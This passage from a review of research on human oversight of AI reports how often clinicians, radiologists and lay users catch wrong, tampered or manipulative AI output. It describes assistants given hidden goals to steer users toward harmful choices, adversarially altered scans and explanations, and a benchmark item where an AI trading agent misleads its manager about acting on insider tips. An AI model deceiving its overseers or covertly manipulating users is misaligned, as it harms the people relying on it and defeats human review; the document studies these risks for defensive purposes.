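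Neither group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found that this number can be large. Thirteen family doctors in Spain interviewed simulated patients by voice while an assistant built on GPT-4o, now an old model, listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Nobody planted errors, but the cases were difficult, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations with visible advice. In 29 of those (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion.

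Doctors might have made some of the 29 shared errors without seeing the assistant's advice. In another 120 consultations, the assistant ran in the background, where the doctors couldn't see its output. It was wrong in 47 of those, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) the doctor made the same wrong diagnosis. Evidently, the same symptoms can mislead both doctors and language models. After statistical adjustment, visible advice raised the rate of shared errors by 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −3 to 37, so the assistant may have misled doctors often or hardly at all.

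The assistant also helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their answers (up to three were allowed) in about 75% of consultations where they saw its advice and 62% where they didn't. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, perhaps because they had little to gain from advice and could still be misled. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

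The doctors in these two studies got no feedback during the task that would have taught them to be wary. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

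Participants still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 sound ones (16%). In signal detection terms, they could to some extent tell wrong recommendations from sound ones (d' of about 1.0) but leaned towards accepting (c of about 0.5). The scoring did not favour this, because more than half of the recommendations were wrong and rejecting all of them would have scored better than accepting all of them.

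The feedback did not noticeably raise the catch rate over time. The first four recommendations were correct, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth, which was wrong. The acceptance rate across all the wrong recommendations was higher, although some of the later cases may have been harder. Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation before they saw the feedback. They rated wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

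Several features of the study make the 50% a rough figure. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted the 50 answers they missed as rejections. Leaving those out raises acceptance of wrong recommendations to 52% and lowers rejection of sound ones to 13%. The participants came from a commercial survey panel, and the researchers did not check their professional licences. The study also had no baseline for decisions made without AI.

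### When clinicians reject too much

The lowest override rate comes from *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an online survey in which 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them disagreed with it. Those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

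Specialists, by contrast, usually kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of these (86%).

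That is the highest catch rate in this group of studies. But in the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists accepted the correction only 139 times (10%). They stuck to their first answer 86% of the time when it was right and 90% of the time when it was wrong. On these counts, they were resisting advice in general rather than picking out the bad advice. Küper and colleagues do report that reliance was stronger on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but only very slightly (a standardised difference of 0.1).

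With the AI's advice, the dermatologists corrected 139 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 82 right ones, a net gain of 57 among 5,352 decisions. That is about 1%, which matches the improvement that Küper and colleagues report. When a dermatologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 71% of the time, so adopting its answer in every disagreement would have gained 815 correct diagnoses. A hospital that looked only at the catch rate would consider these dermatologists excellent reviewers, even though they made almost no use of the system.

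In a study of ear disease, clinicians who rejected an AI's prediction were usually wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images, then diagnose them again three months later with predictions from an AI that was right on 95 of them. In 499 cases, the clinician's original diagnosis had differed from the AI's prediction. The second time, clinicians accepted the prediction in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. Only 33 of the 104 rejections led to a correct diagnosis.

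When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they reached the correct diagnosis in 8 of 48 cases, the lowest rate of the three groups. Senior residents were correct in 14 of 30 cases, and professors in 11 of 26. Even the professors would have been right more often if they had accepted the answers they rejected.

The published counts can also be used to estimate how often these clinicians caught the AI's real errors. With five wrong predictions and 13 clinicians, there were 65 chances to catch one. When clinicians initially disagreed with a wrong prediction, they followed it 16 times and replaced it with the right diagnosis 33 times. In at most 16 other cases, they could have rejected it but chosen another wrong diagnosis. They therefore overrode between 67% and 75% of the wrong predictions they initially disagreed with. Since at most 49 of the 104 rejections were of wrong predictions,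 at least 55 were of correct ones.

Yi and colleagues attribute some overrides to the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice, not to doubts about the AI. In 33 cases, a clinician first made a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's, then gave a wrong answer three months later with the AI's correct prediction on the screen. Such inconsistency produces some overrides in any check, and a few of them will fall on wrong outputs by chance.

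### Why the rates differ

The table gives the override rate where the published numbers allow it. Otherwise, it gives the percentage of answers that clinicians got right when the AI's advice was wrong, and these figures are marked "right".

| Study | Participants and task | Share of advice that was wrong | Override rate | Unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and students, heart sounds | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | 58% in the last block | Level throughout, and above the assisted score in the last three blocks |
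| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20%, 25% and 46% right, by rising experience | None |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Pesapane's study) | 6 radiologists, mammograms | 30% | About 64% when the AI came first | 86% right, on unaltered cases only |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents, written breast cases | About half | 45% right (early), 89% right (advanced) | None; 77% and 91% right with sound advice |
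| Aneurysm study | 9 readers, brain scans | 10 of 20 scans had a false marking | 23%, 47% and 63% right, by rising experience | 63%, 60% and 63% right |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians, written cases | 50% | About 62% right (estimate) | None; 90.5% right with sound advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors, simulated consultations | 36%, unplanned | 43% | 60% avoided the same error unprompted |
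| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians, written cases | 52% | 50% | None |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists, skin lesions | At least 11% | 86% of cases where the first answer was right | 100% by definition, since only right first answers count |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 ear specialists and trainees, ear images | 5%, unplanned | 67–75% where the clinician had first disagreed | 54%, 65% and 79% right, by rising experience |

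Some of the variation comes from which cases the researchers counted. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI gives the wrong answer on 100 cases, each with only two possible answers. A reviewer would judge 60 of them correctly alone, and keeps 80% of those right answers when the AI contradicts them. On the other 40, the AI's answer matches the reviewer's mistake, and the reviewer never changes it. The reviewer therefore overrides the AI in 48 cases. The override rate is 48% if all 100 cases are counted, as in the heart-sound experiment, but 80% if only cases where the reviewer's first answer was right are counted, as in the dermatology study. The gap between 58% and 86% in the table could arise this way even if the physicians and the dermatologists were equally resistant to bad advice.

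The 48% figure is closer to what an organisation needs to know, because the AI will also make errors on cases its reviewers find hard. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding what to fix. If reviewers abandon many right answers, the problem is how they treat the advice, but if they keep nearly all of them and still miss errors, they need better evidence or more knowledge of the task.

Knowledge of the particular task seems to matter more than years in the profession. The residents who resisted wrong risk estimates had completed a rotation in breast radiology, and the general practitioners who did best knew some dermatology. Seniority gave doctors no advantage in the heart-sound experiment. This may be because they came from many specialties, and a long career in anaesthesiology, for example, may involve little practice at telling heart murmurs apart. Only about 17% of the participants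 had ever used digital auscultation (listening to recorded or amplified heart sounds).

Clinicians probably also override large errors more often than small ones. In the resident study, the wrong risk estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents could compare them with written findings. Pesapane's team moved its recommendations by only one category, which kept them plausible, and the radiologists had to judge the images themselves. Even the most experienced radiologists followed the AI in 30% of the altered cases, whereas the advanced residents' performance barely fell. An attacker who can choose the size of the error would choose a small one that is still large enough to change the decision.

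How often the AI is wrong should also affect how wary people are, but these studies can't show by how much, because their tasks, participants and scoring also differ. In most of them the AI was wrong at least 30% of the time. Yi and colleagues used an AI with a realistic error rate of 5%, but that left only five wrong predictions to analyze. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The rates in the table are therefore more useful for showing what makes wrong advice hard to resist than for predicting how many errors a particular hospital would catch.

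## How often people spot deliberate attacks on images, models and explanations

In nearly all of the clinical experiments, the AI's advice was wrong but the scan, recording or case description was sound, so a doctor who looked closely could still find the right answer. An attacker may also change the evidence, or the system's explanation or goal. In experiments with such attacks, detection rates ranged from about 8% to 99%, partly because only some participants knew to look for something wrong.

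### Altered medical images

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, built a model that classified mammograms as showing cancer or not, then altered the images by adding what looked like cancerous tissue to healthy breasts and removing real cancers from others. The alterations changed the model's answer for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had first classified correctly. Removing a cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one did so in 209 of 319.

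If a cancer has disappeared from the image, the model's "no cancer" matches what the radiologist sees. The radiologist can then catch the error only by recognising the image as a fake or by consulting something else, such as an earlier scan. Zhou and colleagues tested whether radiologists could recognise the fakes. Five breast radiologists labelled images as real, not real or unsure, in five sessions:

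1. They viewed 100 mammograms that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They labelled 100 more real mammograms, without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They labelled 436 images, about half of them fake.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Nobody explained what to look for.
5. They labelled 440 new images, about half of them fake.

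| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (less than 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

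The study's headline detection range of 29% to 71% comes from the third session and leaves out false alarms. Reader 2 identified 51% of the fakes but also called 35% of the real images fake, for a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.4. Reader 1 had the lowest catch rate but a d' of about 1.0, so Reader 1 was better than Reader 2 at telling real images from fakes but more reluctant to call an image fake. Reader 4's d' was about 2.1. Neither experience nor effort explains these differences. Readers 2 and 5 spent the most time on the images and had the lowest overall accuracy.

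On average, the readers labelled 64% of images correctly both before and after the training, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it showed promise. After training, they caught about 3 percentage points more fakes but recognised about 5 points fewer real images, which looks more like greater suspicion than greater skill. Only Reader 3 clearly benefited. Reader 5, the least experienced, called real images fake more often than actual fakes after the training. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes.

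The second session contained no fakes, yet three of the five radiologists called at least 40% of the images fake. The labelling task itself had presumably made them suspicious, since one of the three possible answers was "not real".

These figures therefore show how well radiologists sort images when they are asked to tell real from fake and half are fake, not how often they would notice a rare fake unprompted. The readers also made no diagnosis and never saw the model's output, so the study can't provide an override rate. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues describe this gap as common, saying that experiments check whether an altered input fools the model and whether it fools a person, but treat the two as independent.

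*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring how often people notice tampering without being warned. The researchers added lung cancers to some CT scans and removed them from others, then had three radiologists diagnose the scans without knowing about the changes. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added cancer and judged the patient healthy in 94% of those with a removed one. Even after learning of the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added cancer and 87% of those with a removed one.

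The warning helped much more with added cancers, perhaps because a radiologist can examine a suspicious growth but has no obvious place to look for a missing one. But the second set contained only 20 scans, and Zhou's readers identified the two kinds of fake about equally often (46% for added cancers and 43% for removed ones, on average). The CT study does establish that radiologists provide little protection when nobody has mentioned tampering, since its radiologists gave almost every altered scan the diagnosis the attacker would have wanted.

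### Altered photographs, with and without the original

Seeing the original image makes a large difference to how often people spot an attack. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested 20 published attacks on image-recognition models, many of which supposedly make changes that people can't see. They collected 1,526 completed questionnaires from computer science students at three institutions. Each contained about 20 images or pairs of images, such as photographs, traffic signs and house numbers.

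| What the students could see | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| The image and three sound images of the same type | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| The image alone | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

(The d' values are calculated from the two published rates. They are rough, because each rate averages over very different attacks.)

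Students who saw only the image flagged more of the altered ones than students who had three examples for comparison. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that people are easier to fool when they don't know what the normal images look like. But these students also flagged almost twice as many unaltered images, and their d' was the lowest of the three groups, so they flagged more altered images because they were more suspicious, not because they were better at spotting attacks.

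The type of change mattered even more than whether students could see the original. When they had three examples for comparison, students flagged 99.1% of images with one conspicuous square patch, but only 17.8% of images that an attack had slightly warped. Students noticed an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time when they could see the original. Without the original, they flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time, since many ordinary photographs have filters too and a reviewer can see the change without having a reason to object.

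The students knew they were looking for differences or suspicious images, so these rates don't measure how often people notice attacks unprompted either. They also worked fast. The median student with three examples took 66 seconds for 20 images.

Liu and colleagues planned to run the same tests with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but gave up after 200 questionnaires because the answers were close to random, even for pairs of completely different pictures. Studies that recruit reviewers online should include a few such pairs, because a low catch rate may only mean that the reviewers weren't paying attention.

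### Attacks on a heating system at home

People who live with an AI system have more time to notice that something is wrong than people who see an image for a few seconds. For McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, 18 people in ten English households used a smart radiator valve for about seven weeks. An AI learned what temperature they wanted at different energy prices and adjusted the heating as the price changed. During the last four weeks, the researchers simulated six attacks on each household, two of each kind:

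- Fake temperature settings, which appeared in the app's log as if the household had entered them
- The same fake settings, but hidden from the log
- False energy prices, three times the normal level, which made the AI turn down the heating just as it would for a genuine price rise

The participants were much better prepared than most users would be. They had a 30-minute training session with a live demonstration of an attack, and each household could earn a £10 voucher for every attack it diagnosed correctly.

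McAreavey and colleagues used interviews, diaries and records of app use, and don't give an overall detection rate. All participants reported that the fake settings in the log were the easiest to detect, the hidden ones harder, and the false prices much harder still. Most people checked the log, and several looked for entries they hadn't made, which works only against fake settings that appear in the log. One participant said she wouldn't have considered anything an attack unless it showed up there. Another missed the false prices and explained afterwards, "I guess I detected what I expected".

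Some people noticed a sign of an attack but didn't realise it was an attack. One participant saw the gauge showing the household's price sensitivity "going haywire" but didn't think it meant anything. Another noticed a strange temperature change during a price attack but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong.

The recommended response to the first two kinds of attack was to reset what the AI had learned. The average number of single-profile resets rose from 0.7 in the first phase of the study to 6.1 in the second. Resetting was recommended for only four of the six attacks, so some resets were probably false alarms or repeats. Resetting during an attack didn't work, because the remaining fake settings corrupted the new profile. The resets also led one participant to stop teaching the AI his preferences, because he expected another attack to undo his work.

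The app offered several explanations of the AI's behaviour, which helped a few people. Two participants detected a price attack using a chart of temperature against price. They reasoned that the AI would choose such a low temperature only if the price were very high, so someone might have changed the price. One of them also avoided a false alarm about a setting of 15°C, because she saw from the chart that it was normal for a price of about 30p.

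Other participants drew the wrong conclusion from the explanations. At least one treated a gauge in the red zone as proof of an attack, although a household's own unusual settings could also cause that reading. Participants used the most detailed charts less than any other feature of the app, both before and during the attacks.

The false prices show why even an accurate explanation may not expose tampering. The AI was lowering the temperature because the price it received was high, as it was supposed to, so users had to doubt the price itself to catch the attack. The households could at least notice signs outside the app, because the room got colder and the valve buzzed when it moved. A clerk reading a false score in an office has no such physical signs.

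### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An attacker can change the explanation without changing the data or the answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions each from subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, with an AI's answer and an explanation for each question. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

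Participants named the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time. In those cases, their trust ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations preserve nearly all of the trust people place in correct answers.

That conclusion depends on leaving out ratings that people said they based on their own knowledge. Someone who knew enough to see that an answer was wrong would probably have given that reason. People who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.4 points higher than wrong ones, so participants could tell them apart to a small extent.

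People were best at telling wrong answers from right ones on easy questions, where their trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The same happened in biology and medicine, where trust averaged 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most persuasive, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. A reviewer who watches for flattering or emotional language would therefore miss the more effective attacks.

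These results don't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted, because the participants never had to accept or reject one. The researchers counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack, but someone might give a 3 because they found the explanation boring rather than because they saw through it. People's decisions can also differ from what their trust would suggest, as they did among the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's experiment.

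In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin measured participants' decisions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave a recommendation and showed how much each piece of information had contributed to it. For some participants, the researchers left the recommendation alone but altered the displayed contributions to push them towards decisions that disadvantaged one group, such as women or Black defendants.

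Altering the explanations worked in most of the tasks. People who saw the altered explanations had a larger gap between groups in false positives when judging income and reoffending than people who saw ordinary ones. They also had a larger gap in false negatives when judging biased texts. The evidence for toxic texts was weaker.

Li and Yin also report that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal in the altered explanations, but they inferred this from participants' ratings of qualities such as transparency and usefulness, which were about the same for altered and ordinary explanations. They did not ask participants whether they suspected tampering. Each participant also saw only one type of explanation, so anyone who found the altered version odd had no ordinary version to compare it with.

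The ratings show that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect tampering. In a second experiment, the researchers altered the explanations to help people make better decisions, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. Those explanations also got similar ratings, so a user survey would not have distinguished them from the explanations that made decisions less fair.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

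An assistant can also give bad advice because someone has instructed it to. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical problems with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some chose a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

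One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | Switched to a harmful way of coping | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
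| Neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.7% |

(The switching rates are shares of decisions, while the other columns are shares of participants. For purchases, the paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral assistant.)

Participants mentioned the signs in their comments after the experiment without being asked about hidden motives, so these figures are the closest these studies come to a rate of spontaneous suspicion. They may be too low, because some people could have had doubts they didn't write down. They also don't show when the suspicion arose, and anyone who became suspicious only while looking back over the conversation had no chance to act on it.

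The list of tactics seems to have made the assistant's manipulation easier to notice when people discussed purchases, but it made almost no difference to their choices. Each group had about 39 people, so the increase from 13.2% to 28.9% is from roughly five people to eleven and could be partly chance. A measure that doubled the number of suspicious users might still not reduce the number of bad purchases.

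Most participants liked the manipulative assistants. Among those who discussed purchases, 86.8% found the assistant with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Among those who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 86.4% and 87.1%.

After talking to the neutral assistant, people switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of decisions, so the hidden goal accounts for about 33 of the 61.4 percentage points. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may have affected even the neutral advice. They had no group that decided without an assistant, which would have shown how often people change their minds anyway. The stakes were also imaginary, and people might look harder at a purchase when their own money is involved.

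### Are attacks harder to catch than accidents?

The claim that people miss more attacks than accidental errors is plausible, because an attacker can choose hard cases and falsify the evidence. A test would need two similar groups of reviewers using the same AI on the same kind of case, with the same share of wrong outputs. One group would see the model's own mistakes, and the other would see errors an attacker had chosen. The accidental errors should be large enough to change a decision, because an attacker wouldn't bother with smaller ones.

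If the second group caught fewer errors, the claim would be right, but we wouldn't know which of the two advantages was responsible. A third group could see the errors the attacker chose, with the evidence left intact. In the housing office, for example, this group would see false scores on vague complaints, with every fire-brigade visit still on file. Any difference between the second and third groups would then come from the falsified evidence.

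None of these studies makes the full comparison.

| Study | Attack | Compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Altered mammograms | Real mammograms | Labels of real or fake |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered photographs and signs | Unaltered ones | Flags |
| McAreavey and colleagues | Three kinds of attack on heating | Each other | Interviews and actions |
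| Fan and colleagues | Persuasive explanations for wrong answers | Explanations for right answers | Trust ratings |
| Li and Yin | Altered explanations | Ordinary explanations | Decisions and ratings |
| Sabour and colleagues | Assistants with a hidden goal | A neutral assistant | Choices and comments |

Most of these studies compare an attacked system with one that is working properly. This shows that attacks do harm, but not that they do more harm than accidental errors. For example, the persuasive explanations would need to be compared with ordinary explanations for the same wrong answers, because people might have trusted those answers almost as much either way.

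Two of the studies support part of the claim. In Li and Yin's experiment, everyone received recommendations from the same AI, including its ordinary mistakes, and the altered explanations still made decisions less fair. Falsified evidence can therefore add to the harm from a model's own errors. But the researchers measured unfairness between groups, not how many wrong recommendations people rejected. The heating study compared the same fake settings with and without traces in the log. Participants found the hidden version harder to detect, even though it lasted 60 minutes and the visible version only 20. This supports the idea that concealment works, but the evidence is participants' own accounts of their performance.

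Other results count against a general rule that people notice attacks less often than accidental failures. Students flagged nearly every image with a conspicuous patch, so some attacks are easier to catch than many accidents. People can also overlook a total malfunction that nobody is trying to hide. In the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, while between 8% and 29% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant volunteered that something seemed off. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but these numbers give no sign that people are worse at noticing an attack than a breakdown.

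## How often reviewers catch errors in AI-written text, code and agent actions

In studies of AI-written text, code and agent actions, people's success at catching errors ranged from about 20% to about 90%, and giving them AI assistance did not reliably help. Reviewers of these outputs may have to find one wrong sentence in a letter to a patient, one faulty line in a program, or one dangerous step among twenty taken by an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps). A risk score or a breast-imaging category is a single value, so a reviewer who doubts it can reject it without searching for the error.

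### How AI assistance affects human corrections

In the largest of these studies, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Some people worked alone. Others had one of two kinds of assistance:

- **Three suggestions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose the final answer. The suggestions appeared in random order without the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't simply take its favourite.
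- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the panel's answer. The table gives the panels' accuracy on the 3,163 items the researchers set aside for testing.

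| Dataset | What people judged | Alone | Three suggestions | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Attune | Which of two AI replies a user had preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% |
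| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| FACTS | Factual questions | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| Diff-Aware | Fair treatment of different groups, based on laws and medical sources | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 61% | 66% | 72% |

Across all 3,957 items, the panels were right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with three suggestions and 64.5% with subtasks. These averages are close because assistance had two large effects in opposite directions, depending on whether the model itself had answered correctly.

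| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong, alone | Accuracy where the model was wrong, assisted | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestions (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Panels working alone got about 500 of those right, but panels with its suggestions got only about 280.

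The overall average hides this loss because the model was right more often than it was wrong. If *a* is the share of items the model gets right, the three suggestions change human accuracy by

*a* × 7.3 − (1 − *a*) × 16.1 percentage points.

The gain and the loss cancel when accuracy *a* is 16.1 ÷ (7.3 + 16.1), or about 69%. Sonnet's accuracy was 65.3%, just below this break-even point, so the formula gives a net change of about −0.8 points, which matches the observed fall from 62.5% to 61.7%. For the subtasks, the break-even point is about 56%. Gemini was right on about 63% of items, so the formula gives a net gain of about 2 points, which also matches the observed change.

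If the model were more accurate, say right 90% of the time, and the two effects stayed the same size, the three suggestions would raise overall human accuracy by about 5 points, but people would still correct 44% fewer of the model's errors. An organisation that judged the assistance by overall accuracy would adopt it and weaken its own check on the model's errors.

### Why people gave up correct answers

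People with three suggestions often had the right answer in front of them. When the model's favourite was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of people who picked a suggestion chose the right one on Liar's Bench, and 16% on Attune. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing at random between them would have done much better. People couldn't see which suggestion the model favoured, so either its written reasons persuaded them or the item misled them as it had misled the model.

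One Liar's Bench item suggests that Sonnet's written reasons swayed people. An AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The answer key labels the message honest because it discloses the tips, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet offered both answers, and its reason for the deceptive one was that the message tried to obscure the basis for the trade. All three people who saw its suggestions called the message deceptive. Their confidence was 50%, 25% and 50%, compared with 75%, 75% and 50% for those working alone. They apparently had doubts but followed the suggestion, much as the junior radiology residents did with wrong risk estimates.

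The loss was largest on the factual questions. Sonnet made its suggestions without web search, so many of them were probably wrong. People given a list of suggestions seem to have settled for one of them, while people working alone may have looked up the answers, though the researchers don't know how many did.

The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the person, but on CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of them and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. Most people therefore reviewed the model's work instead of contributing their own.

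Splitting up a question can also create errors that the model didn't make. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three people saw only its intermediate steps. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. One of them had seen the right name in the first round but reasoned their way to a different one in the second.

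Unassisted people remain useful partly because they make different mistakes from the models. The correlation between people's and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. A second model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human reviewer, even if it is more accurate overall.

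### How far these results can be trusted

Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational. They collected the data for each condition in separate studies over a month, and their records don't show random assignment. People who signed up for one condition may have been more careful than those who signed up for another. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the results can't show which kind is better.

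"Where the model was wrong" means that the model answered incorrectly when tested on its own. The advice a person saw could differ from that answer, especially on factual questions, where the model had web search when tested but not when assisting people.

Voting doesn't explain the loss, because individuals' accuracy on the model's errors also fell. With every dataset weighted equally, it fell by 12.6 points with three suggestions (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and by 10.8 points with subtasks (8.0 to 13.7). These intervals account for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

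Nobody tampered with these outputs, and a model's own errors tend to fall on items that are hard for people too. This helps explain why even unassisted panels got only about 37% of those items right. People would probably do better with altered answers on easier items.

The researchers also report two data-processing mistakes that anyone running such a test could repeat. First, older data had given the unassisted condition about seven answers per factual question instead of three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this reversed the apparent effect of assistance. Second, on CulturalBench, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. They corrected both mistakes before calculating the results above.

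### Patient messages and discharge summaries

Many hospitals now use AI to draft messages and clinical notes, assuming that a clinician will correct them. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use such tools, points out that studies of AI note-taking in hospitals have mostly measured time saved and workload, which don't show whether clinicians catch errors.

Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by planting errors in drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

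- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that dismissed diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug in a child

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%). On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. With so few doctors, these rates are imprecise. For an error that 13 doctors missed, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%.

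Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four doctors must have edited each draft and still left the error in it. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those reviews as successful.

The doctors' opinions of the tool would have been equally misleading. After the exercise, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

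Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors might catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic where fewer than four in 18 drafts contain one.

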